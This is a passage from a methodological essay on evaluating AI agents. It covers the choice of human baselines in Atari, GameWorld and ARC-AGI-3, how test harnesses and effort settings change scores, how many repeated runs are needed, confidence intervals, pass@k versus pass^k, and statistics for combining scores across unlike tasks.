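These arguments are hard to settle because people use a human baseline to answer different questions. The record is the obvious test of a claim that a program plays Breakout better than any person, and a tester's score is irrelevant to it. A company considering giving some of its work to an agent needs to know how well its own staff do that work with their usual tools and deadlines, rather than how well a world champion would do it. Epoch AI, a research group, does something like this when it grades models against the standard it expects of its employees. To find out whether an agent learns unfamiliar things as quickly as people do, researchers need to compare it with beginners, because anyone with practice has already done the learning.

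The 2015 tester had two hours of practice, which is too much for a beginner and far too little for an expert, and one professional tester is a poor sample of the public.

On Atari, a badly chosen human baseline distorted the scores themselves, because they were calculated relative to it. A success rate isn't calculated from a human score, but a bad baseline can still lead people to the wrong conclusion about the rate. If developers report that an agent passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks and "humans" pass 55%, readers will take this as a claim about people in general, even if the human figure comes from one person on one afternoon.

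### Two students and 34 games

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris, Minesweeper and a version of Super Mario. The best result was a success rate of 21.2%, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. (The models date from early 2026 or before, and today's would probably do better.)

For comparison, two postgraduate students in computer science attempted the tasks. The "novice" had no previous exposure to the benchmark's games or tasks. This presumably refers to the benchmark's versions of them, since nearly all computer scientists have seen Minesweeper. The "expert" had studied all the rules and practised the controls. The novice passed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%.

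Both students were far ahead of every agent, and no plausible flaw in the human test would reverse that result. But once an agent passes 65% of the tasks, it will score between the two students, and the comparison will be hard to interpret. With only one person in each role, nobody can tell how much of the 22-point gap between the students comes from practice and how much from one being better at games, and a third student might score 45% or 85%.

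Ouyang and colleagues did take care to give people and agents the same budget of 100 actions per task. A person's action was a click or a key press, and an agent's was one command, which usually lasted between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Equal budgets don't make the conditions equal, though:

- The game pauses while a model decides what to do. This is deliberate, because the benchmark is meant to measure decisions and not speed. But in a game like Flappy Bird, unlimited thinking time is a great advantage over anyone who plays at normal speed.
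- Every prompt gives the agent the rules and the controls. In that respect the agent resembles the expert, who had studied them, more than the novice.
- The expert had practised, and the agents had no practice sessions, although their developers may have trained them on text about such well-known games.

Neither student is an exact match for the agents. The novice is probably the better comparison for an untrained agent, and the expert better shows how much of the benchmark is possible within 100 actions.

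### ARC-AGI-3 and first-time players

ARC-AGI-3 has the most thorough human baseline among these benchmarks, and it builds the human result into the agent's score, as Atari researchers did. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, which combine earlier ideas in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, and the other 110 are held back for official tests and competitions.

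The design removes some of the advantages people had on Atari. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go", so players have nothing like River Raid's fuel to recognise. They rely on ideas the designers expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, bounce and fall. They are also turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

The agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level that it completes:

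level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions that the median human player took and a is the number that the agent took. If the median player needed 60 actions, an agent that needs 60 gets 100%. An agent that needs 120 gets 25%, because the ratio is squared, and one that needs 50 would get 144% but for the cap at 115%. A level that the agent doesn't complete earns nothing. The scores for the levels are then combined into a score for the game, with more weight on later levels.

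ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains where the human numbers come from. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in person in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Participants received about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and got the same information as the agents, and nobody told them that the games had anything to do with AI. Only first attempts count, because a second attempt partly reflects what the player learned on the first. An earlier preview collected results online, but ARC Prize decided not to use them for scoring because some people might have played anonymously before they logged in.

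The baseline was stricter at launch. The Decoder reported that h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, with the best left out as a possible outlier. ARC Prize later found a level in which an early choice, made without the information to choose well, could rule out the shortest solution. Under the strict baseline, an unlucky player lost a lot of credit there without having reasoned badly. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player, or the upper of the two middle players if the number of players is even.

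The choice of human can greatly change an agent's score on a single level. If the second-best player took 40 actions, the median player took 60 and an agent took 80, the agent gets 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. But switching to the median, together with raising the cap from 100% to 115%, added only about half a percentage point to scores. Agents were still scoring under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, and an agent that completes no levels gets zero whichever human it is compared with. The baseline matters more for agents that finish most levels.

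### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's central claim about people is that they can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two participants beat each game, not that a typical participant beat them all. In the data for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players solved the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. Many of the others came close. On bp35, four players got through eight of the nine levels but failed the last.

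The 100% human score also partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the games. If testers found a game too hard, the designers revised it or left it out. This is a reasonable way to build a test of things people can do and machines can't, but it would give humans a score of 100% however hard the original games were.

Earlier versions had similar problems. For the first ARC-AGI, the foundation had two people try the private tasks, and they scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) acknowledges that this was not a reliable baseline, and adds that other groups' tests of the public tasks differed in participants, motivation, time limits and interface. One of those tests, *H-ARC* (2024), reports the average person's performance separately from the share of tasks that anybody solved, with optimistic and pessimistic estimates to allow for people who dropped out. The average is a fair comparison for one agent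 making one attempt at each task, while the share that anybody solved is more like the result of running many different agents and counting a task as solved if any of them passes.

An agent that completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 with 20% more actions than the median player would score 69%, since (1 / 1.2)² is about 0.69. The average participant solved fewer than half of the games they tried. Another agent could get the same score by playing most levels very efficiently and failing the rest. A score of about 70% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do 70% of what a person can. ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that the agent matched the median player's efficiency on every level, but with the cap now at 115%, an agent can also reach 100% by making up for a slow level with some fast ones.

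The median on the hardest levels also comes from few people. A player who never finishes a level has no total for it, so h has to come from those who finish. In the published data, two of 12 players finished the last level of sp80, so the "median human" there is one of the two best players.

### Errors in both directions

Human baselines can err in either direction, so readers can't apply the same correction to all of them. On Atari they mostly made agents look better than they were, because the reference human had hardly practised. But a baseline can just as easily make an agent look worse, and sometimes a single decision about the baseline does both.

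ARC Prize, for example, paid a participant who was stuck on a hard game only $5 for solving it, and the participant might have solved one or two easier games in the same time. If some people gave up for this reason, the solve rate of 42% is too low, and an agent that solves more than that looks better than it should. But the people who gave up would mostly have been slow players, and their actions would not have been counted. Their absence would make the median player look more efficient and lower every agent's score.

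The scoring rule, which counts only actions in the game, has a similar two-sided effect. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent's internal computation doesn't count against its score, however long it takes. An agent could write a program that imitates the game and test hundreds of plans on it before making a move, while a person in a 90-minute session with other games to play can't do anything comparable. On the other hand, the paper argues in its full title that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. People see the grid as a picture, while models commonly receive it as rows of numbers. The numbers contain the same information but are harder to interpret, just as a chess position is harder to read from a list of squares than from a board.

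Models may also be more familiar with the games than the human players are. ARC-AGI-3 describes a test of Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, in which the model's reasoning correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. The foundation requires human players to be new to the games but can't reliably apply the same rule to models, which is one reason it keeps most of the new games secret.

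A comparison can also put the agent at a disadvantage if the humans had more context. Many tasks in coding benchmarks come from real projects, and the programmers who originally solved them often knew the code well. An agent starts with only the files and a description of the problem, like a new employee. If it takes longer or does worse than those programmers, that is partly because it lacks their knowledge of the code. If METR had timed maintainers instead of newcomers, its tasks would have counted as shorter and the agents' time horizons would have come out lower.

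The fair comparison again depends on the question. A company that already employs the maintainers should compare the agent with them, including the context they have, because it is choosing between the two. That comparison would be a poor measure of whether the agent is as good at programming as a person with the same information.

### What evaluators report about the people

Readers can allow for a weak baseline only if they know how the testers obtained it, and benchmark papers often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports of 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and 47 gave its score. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. These benchmarks consist mostly of questions about pictures, so the audit doesn't show how common such omissions are in agent benchmarks. But time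 limits matter at least as much for agents, because their tasks take longer.

The baselines discussed so far compare as follows:

| Baseline | People | Preparation | Limits | What the agent is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2015 | One professional tester | About 2 hours per game | 5 minutes per episode | Average of about 20 episodes |
| Atari, records | Whoever holds the record | Up to the player | Typically several hours of play | Best score ever submitted |
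| *GameWorld* | Two postgraduates | None for one, rules and practice for the other | 100 actions per task | Each student's success rate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 458 members of the public | None | One attempt per game, in 90-minute sessions | Median number of actions per level |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the human results and any differences between the test people took and the model's. That last requirement would cover most of the problems in this section, including *GameWorld*'s pauses and the uncounted computation in ARC-AGI-3.

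A human baseline isn't always possible, because qualified people may be too few or too expensive, and some tasks would take them weeks. In such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why they have no baseline and to offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement, and explain why it is useful. This seems better than a token baseline of one or two colleagues, which can look more informative in a results table than it is.

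ARC Prize released step-by-step recordings of all 342 plays of its public games. Anyone who objects to the median player as the baseline can recalculate an agent's score on those games from the recordings, using the best player or the slowest one who finished. The average human scores that Atari researchers still use come without a record of the individual games, so nobody can do the same with them.

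## Test settings and repeated runs

When researchers report that a new agent beats an old one, the difference may arise because they tested the two under different settings or because one had a lucky run. A fair comparison needs both matching settings and repeated runs of each agent, since neither makes up for the lack of the other.

### Life signals, action sets and best policies

Besides time caps and sticky actions, Atari researchers disagreed about how much an agent may be told about a game. Many games give the player several lives, and the ALE can report how many are left. Mnih and colleagues used this signal to end a training episode whenever DQN lost a life, although they tested it on whole games. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so DQN lost all its future points each time it died in training, which made the danger easy to learn. An agent that trains on whole games has to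 learn from the points alone that losing a life is bad. Toromanoff and colleagues call it unfair to compare an agent trained with the signal to one trained without it. Machado and colleagues recommend that nobody use the signal, and they mention a study in which it made an agent worse.

Researchers could also shorten the list of actions. In many games, most of the 18 joystick actions have no effect, and the ALE can supply a minimal set that leaves those out. An agent with the minimal set wastes less time on useless moves, but it starts with information that a general learner is supposed to find out for itself. The minimal set for some games also changed between versions of the software, and Toromanoff and colleagues attribute a problem in reproducing Breakout results to this change.

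Two papers could also report the same number of training episodes even though their agents had received different amounts of training. Early experiments trained each agent for a fixed number of episodes. A good player's episodes usually last longer, so an agent that improved early got more practice than a slow learner, which exaggerated the difference between them. Machado and colleagues recommend measuring training in frames instead, including skipped frames.

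An agent changes throughout training, so researchers have to decide which version to report. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN at regular intervals and reported the best version, and many later papers did the same. This tends to inflate the reported score, because the highest result is partly luck. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 1,000 points and its test scores have a standard deviation of 100. The best of 50 tests will typically be about 1,225. Testing the chosen version again and reporting the new score removes this bias.

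But a fresh test wouldn't show that the agent later got worse. On Centipede, an older learning method called Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it. DQN was more stable, but its best score was much lower, so a table of best scores would show only that Sarsa(λ) was ahead.

### Rainbow under standard rules

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the combined effect of several of these settings. They retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal, but kept the 30-minute cap and 200 million frames of the original work. With the world record as 100%, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% and its mean from 24.10% to 17.09%.

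Under the standard rules, Rainbow's median score dropped by 1.59 points, from 4.20% to 2.61%. When DQN and Rainbow both trained under these rules, Rainbow led by 1.8 points, so the change in settings mattered almost as much as several years of better algorithms. DQN's median was therefore about 0.8%. A reader who compared that with Rainbow's original 4.20% would credit Rainbow with a gain of 3.4 points, nearly twice its lead under the same rules.

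Settings may not explain the whole drop. The original Rainbow scores came from a single run, and so did the new ones on most games, though 14 games had five runs. The new scores also came from a different implementation of the algorithm. A median over 58 games depends heavily on the few games near the middle, so luck on those games could have moved it.

### The 30-point harness gap on ARC-AGI-3

For a language-model agent, the settings include the harness, the tools, the prompt and the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar grid games, in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness (both results from ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

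ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the model's predecessor from September. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the history with a summary (compaction).

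| Effort level | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the effort level changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the adapter. Because the effect of effort depends on the harness, a report that names only the effort level leaves out most of what a reader needs. ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six effort levels. This is a mild form of the Atari habit of reporting the best version, though the gap between the harnesses is large at every effort level.

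OpenAI had explained the gap about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

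Scores from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model release, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, an apparent gain of 92 points. But the first score comes from the standard harness, and the second matches the score with the adapter. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, which is still enormous for under two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing the arrival of artificial general intelligence on the basis of the higher score.

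The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores came from different games as well as different harnesses. OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, while the 30.2% appears in ARC Prize's table alongside GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which is not a public-set score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, so they were easier for it. If OpenAI's settings had raised the 7.78% in the same proportion as the 13.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5.

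### A fixed harness or a tuned one

ARC Prize argues that because its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. It also believes that a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. The standard harness can also separate models that the tuned harness no longer can. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both score about 100% in the tuned harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 7.6 points in the standard one.

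OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with retained reasoning and that customers use them that way in its products, so a test without it measures a system that nobody uses. This is a fair point. Using the same harness for every model isn't automatically neutral, because a harness that discards reasoning harms a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than a model trained to write good notes.

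It would be a mistake, though, to let developers choose their own harnesses and then rank the results as if they measured only the models. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

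Which harness is better depends on what the score is used for. Someone choosing a product should look at the tuned score, because the product includes the harness. A researcher comparing a new model with the last one needs to test both in the same harness. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, with labels. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, told The Decoder that differing settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if reports state the settings and the cost.

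The effect isn't peculiar to puzzle games. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. One was their own minimal harness, nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. They repeated every test ten times, so chance can't explain large differences:

| Model, at its developers' suggested temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
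|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 scores twice as high as DeepSWE-preview in one harness but about the same in R2E-Gym. Anyone who saw only the R2E-Gym results would conclude that the two models are equally capable. DeepSWE-preview had trained in R2E-Gym, which may explain its 3-point advantage there. The study doesn't establish why Devstral-2 loses nearly half its passes there.

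The temperature setting can also affect scores. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero in nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed.

### A hundred runs of five Atari methods

Two training runs of the same Atari method give different scores even with identical settings. Each run starts with a differently initialised network and tries different random actions, and early differences influence what the agent sees next. Training takes a lot of computing time, so researchers usually did only a few runs. Five runs on each of 50 or more games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

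In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) used Atari 100k, a benchmark that takes less computation and so let them do many more runs. It has 26 games and allows only 100,000 steps of training on each, or two to three hours of play. They trained five influential methods (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per method. Most published results on this benchmark were based on three or five runs.

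To imitate a typical paper, Agarwal and colleagues drew a handful of their 100 runs at random and calculated the median score over the 26 games. They repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied so much that a small sample could easily put the wrong method first. DER, for instance, may well be better than OTR, although its published median is lower. A reasonably stable median took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed would be enough.

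They also compared SPR with itself. Even with 100 runs on each side, one median could come out 20% higher than the other by chance. Detecting a real improvement of 25% took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took about 100.

Using only a few runs can also bias the median score across games. Noise changes which games fall in the middle of the ranking, and the resulting errors may not cancel out. SPR's expected median human-normalised score differed by 3 percentage points between 5 and 100 runs, compared with its 8-point lead over one version of DrQ.

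Researchers also had an old habit of reporting maximum scores. CURL's published scores relied on a protocol of this kind, while DER's were averages at the end of training, and CURL appeared to be the better method. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, DER did far better than CURL.

Few research groups can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing an interval with the score. They calculate it with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

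1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the overall score from these draws.
3. Repeat many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The confidence interval is fairly reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. Using the interquartile mean instead of the median makes it considerably narrower. Fixing the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) can't replace repeated runs, because the result shows only what happens with that seed. Even with the same seed, graphics processors introduce small differences between runs. Two sets of 100 DER runs with the same seeds had only weakly related scores.

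### The same agent, ten times

Unlike on Atari, each new run of a language-model agent is a new attempt at the tasks by the same, already trained model. Repeating runs is much easier because nothing has to be retrained, but ten runs don't show how much the result depended on luck in training. For example, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training, scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym against Qwen's 23.9%, each averaged over ten runs. This particular DeepSWE-preview is clearly better, but only a second training run could show whether the same training recipe would work as well again, which is what Atari researchers asked.

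Bjarnason and colleagues tested the three models in both harnesses, at the suggested temperature and at zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and was typically 1.5.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't help here either, and the spread was sometimes wider. A word still changed occasionally, which affected everything after it. In two attempts at the same Django task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "search" in one and "check" in the other. The "search" attempt looked inside a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The "check" attempt searched the whole directory, found the right place and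 passed.

With a standard deviation of 1.5, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A developer who ran an agent ten times and published the best result would typically gain a little over 2 points, and many claimed improvements are no larger than that. But the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6.0 points in the six months before OpenAI gave up on the benchmark, which is more than two single runs would usually differ by chance.

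Researchers can calculate how many runs they need:

runs per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The constants limit false alarms to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36.

The three models passed between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. Today's strongest agents would probably vary less between runs, because a task that an agent always passes adds no variation. Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation on longer tasks, since small early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and attempts that diverge early can still reach the same correct answer.

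### Which tasks happened to be in the test

Repeated runs show how an agent's score varies on the same tasks. A reader usually wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of that kind, and then the choice of tasks is a further source of error. If the tasks are a random sample, the usual 95% interval for a single run is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 70%, this gives ±9 points on 100 tasks and ±4 points on 500. An interval of ±1 point would take about 8,000 tasks. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. An agent that passed all of 100 tasks would get an interval of ±0, although an agent with a true rate of 97% would manage that about one time in 20.

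Running the same tasks again reduces only part of this error. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two parts:

variance of the success rate = B / n + W / (n × T)

B is the variance between tasks, which is large if some are much harder than others. W is the variance between attempts at the same task, and T is the number of attempts per task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, W/T. If an agent passes 70% of 500 tasks and B makes up 70% of the total variance, ten runs cost ten times as much as one but narrow the interval only from ±4.0 points to ±3.4. With a fixed budget, it is better to try more tasks than to repeat a few, at least until the agent has tried every task in the benchmark.

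Repeated attempts at the same question are not independent results. Mustahsan and colleagues gave several models 64 attempts at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. GPT-5 with web search answered 77.3% correctly. Treating its 3,200 attempts as independent would give an interval of about ±1.5 points, but the reported interval is roughly ±8.5 points because there were only 50 questions.

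The share of variance that comes from the tasks, B / (B + W), is called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing it beside the success rate as a measure of consistency, and they advise trusting an improvement only if the ICC rises too. Their results for the hardest level of GAIA, 26 questions with 64 attempts at each, show why that advice is risky:

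| Model, with web search | Success rate | B, between questions | W, between attempts | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the higher ICC that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o. But W, which can be calculated from the other values they published, was more than twice as high for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results were consistent because it failed nearly every question nearly every time. The ICC rose because GPT-5 could answer some questions and not others. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would have an ICC of zero, though most users would be very happy with it. W, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting, is easier to interpret.

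When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Suppose agent A passes 70% of 500 tasks and agent B passes 73%. As separate results, the two have widely overlapping intervals. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, ignores the tasks on which the agents agree:

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

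where a is the number of tasks that only A passes and b is the number that only B passes. A value above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance at the usual 5% level. If A alone passes 15 tasks and B alone passes 30, the value is 4.4, so the 3-point lead is probably real. If the numbers are 50 and 65, the lead is the same but the value is 1.7, and the lead could easily be luck. Two success rates on their own can't distinguish these cases. A reader needs the result for each task.

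### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators can also report the variation between attempts directly. For k attempts at each task:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds
- **pass^k** is the chance that all of them succeed

If every attempt is independent and has a 60% chance, then for five attempts:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99.0%

pass^5 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

The same agent therefore looks almost perfect or almost useless, depending on which number a developer prints.

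Real agents show a smaller gap between pass@5 and pass^5 because tasks differ in difficulty. Devstral-2 in nano-agent passed 63.5% of tasks per attempt. If it had that chance on every task, it would pass 99.4% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 10.3% on all five (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues measured 76.2% and 49.1%. Devstral-2 passes about half the tasks reliably and fails about a quarter even with five attempts, so luck matters mainly on the rest.

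They estimate both quantities from all ten runs instead of using only five. For a task that an agent passed in c of m runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. If an agent passed a task in 6 of 10 runs, then pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark result.

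The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. If agent A always passes the same half of the tasks and agent B has a 40% chance of passing any task on each attempt, A leads by 50% to 40% on single attempts. B leads by 92% to 50% on pass@5, which requires at least one success in five attempts, and A leads by 50% to 1% on pass^5, which requires all five to succeed.

Like best-policy reporting on Atari, pass@k gives credit for the best of several tries. Researchers who report pass@k honestly at least disclose this and state the number of tries. An Atari researcher who finds a good version of an agent can save it, retest it to confirm that it is better, and use it again, but a lucky attempt at one programming task doesn't make the agent any better at the next.

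Pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with a thorough test suite can run an agent five times and keep the patch that works, so pass@5 describes the programmer's results, at up to five times the cost. A customer who receives five different answers about a refund can't tell which is right, so pass^k is more relevant for an agent that deals with customers unsupervised.

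### How often reports give intervals

Bjarnason and colleagues write that most researchers run an agent once per task, and that papers too rarely state the number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues describe the same habit, and add that some reports average three runs but still give no interval. Neither team counted reports, so these are informed impressions.

Evaluators differ in how many runs they do and whether they report intervals. METR runs an agent six times on each task and publishes 95% intervals. Dreadnode gave each of its 22 models one attempt per challenge. ARC Prize's table for GPT-6 Astra has one score per effort level and no intervals. The table still supports the comparison of harnesses, where the gaps are 36 points or more, but it doesn't show that high effort (99.9%) works better in the adapter than maximum effort (98.6%). Ten runs at each of the two levels would cost about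 $360,000.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that, apart from cost, researchers have little incentive to use careful statistics unless reviewers insist, because careful statistics usually lead to more modest claims. By 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had put a question about error bars on its checklist for authors, but a company that announces a model on its own website doesn't have to fill in such a checklist.

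## Averaging results over unlike tasks

An Atari experiment produces 50 or 60 scores, one per game. Most readers want to know which agent is better, so researchers combine the scores into a single number. Human-normalised scores share a scale, but a percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement on every game. An agent can't get much past 780 per cent on Boxing, while the world record on Video Pinball works out at about 4.6 million per cent. However researchers combine such scores, they are deciding how much each game should count.

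### Eight scores and four summaries

Suppose an agent has these human-normalised scores on eight games, where 1 is the reference human:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 3, 33

The agent does worse than the human on five of the eight games, but its mean score is 39.3 / 8 = 4.91, which could be misread as playing nearly five times as well as the human. A single game contributes 33 of the 39.3 points, so the mean would still be 4.13 if the agent scored zero on the other seven.

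The median is the middle score, or here the average of the two middle ones: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. The 33 no longer distorts the result, but most of the other scores have little effect on it either. If the three lowest all fell to zero, the median would stay at 0.70, even though the agent would then fail completely at three games instead of one.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest:

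(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.6) / 4 = 0.80

If each game has several runs, the runs from all the games are pooled before any are dropped, so a game can lose one lucky run and keep the others.

As a replacement for the mean, they suggest the optimality gap. This is how far the agent falls short of a target on average, with no credit for going beyond it. The target is usually the human score of 1:

optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − score)

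For the eight games, that is (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 8 = 0.41, and lower is better.

| Summary | Original scores | Three lowest fall to 0 | Highest doubles to 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.91 | 4.88 | 9.04 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| IQM | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Optimality gap | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The IQM also leaves out some improvements. If the agent raised its two worst scores from 0 and 0.1 to 0.2, the IQM would still be 0.80. Progress on the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, would not change the IQM as long as those games stayed in the lowest quarter, but it would reduce the optimality gap.

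Agarwal and colleagues found outliers like the 33. Two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a mean over 55 games, James Bond alone adds at least 0.9 to each agent's score, nearly as much as human-level play on all 55 would. They also found that the agents' ranking depended on which summary statistic was used. Newer agents tended to do better on the median and the IQM but worse on the optimality gap, apparently because they had improved on games they already played well and got worse on games where they scored below human level.

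A performance profile avoids choosing a summary. For every threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above it:

profile(τ) = runs with a score above τ / all runs

With one run on each of the eight games, the profile is 50% at a threshold of 0.5, 37.5% at 1 and 12.5% at 10. If one agent's curve is higher at every threshold, that agent is better by any of these summaries, but on large suites the curves usually cross. For instance, IQN's curve is below Rainbow's at thresholds under 2 and above it from 2 up, so Rainbow reaches a modest score more often and IQN reaches a very high one more often.

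Outliers can also pull a mean down. Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten hard games and got a mean of 0.54, an IQM of 0.65 and a median of 0.69. The mean is lowest because Wayfarer did very badly on a few games. After 100 million frames, the reusable skills that Wayfarer discovers had multiplied its median by 2.51, its IQM by 1.44 and its mean by 1.21. Reporting only the median would have shown a 151% improvement, while reporting only the mean would have shown 21%.

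Lintunen and Machado reported all of these, along with the optimality gap and 95% intervals. Agarwal and colleagues had recommended nearly the same set five years earlier, when they released rliable, a free software library that does the calculations. So the tools are still in use in 2026, but one paper is not enough to tell how common they are. Machado is also not a typical user, since he has worked on Atari evaluation since at least 2017.

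### Success rates have no outliers

In a pass-or-fail benchmark, each task counts as 1 or 0, so on a benchmark of 500 tasks, no single task can change the success rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. One task therefore can't dominate the average the way the game James Bond can in Atari results.

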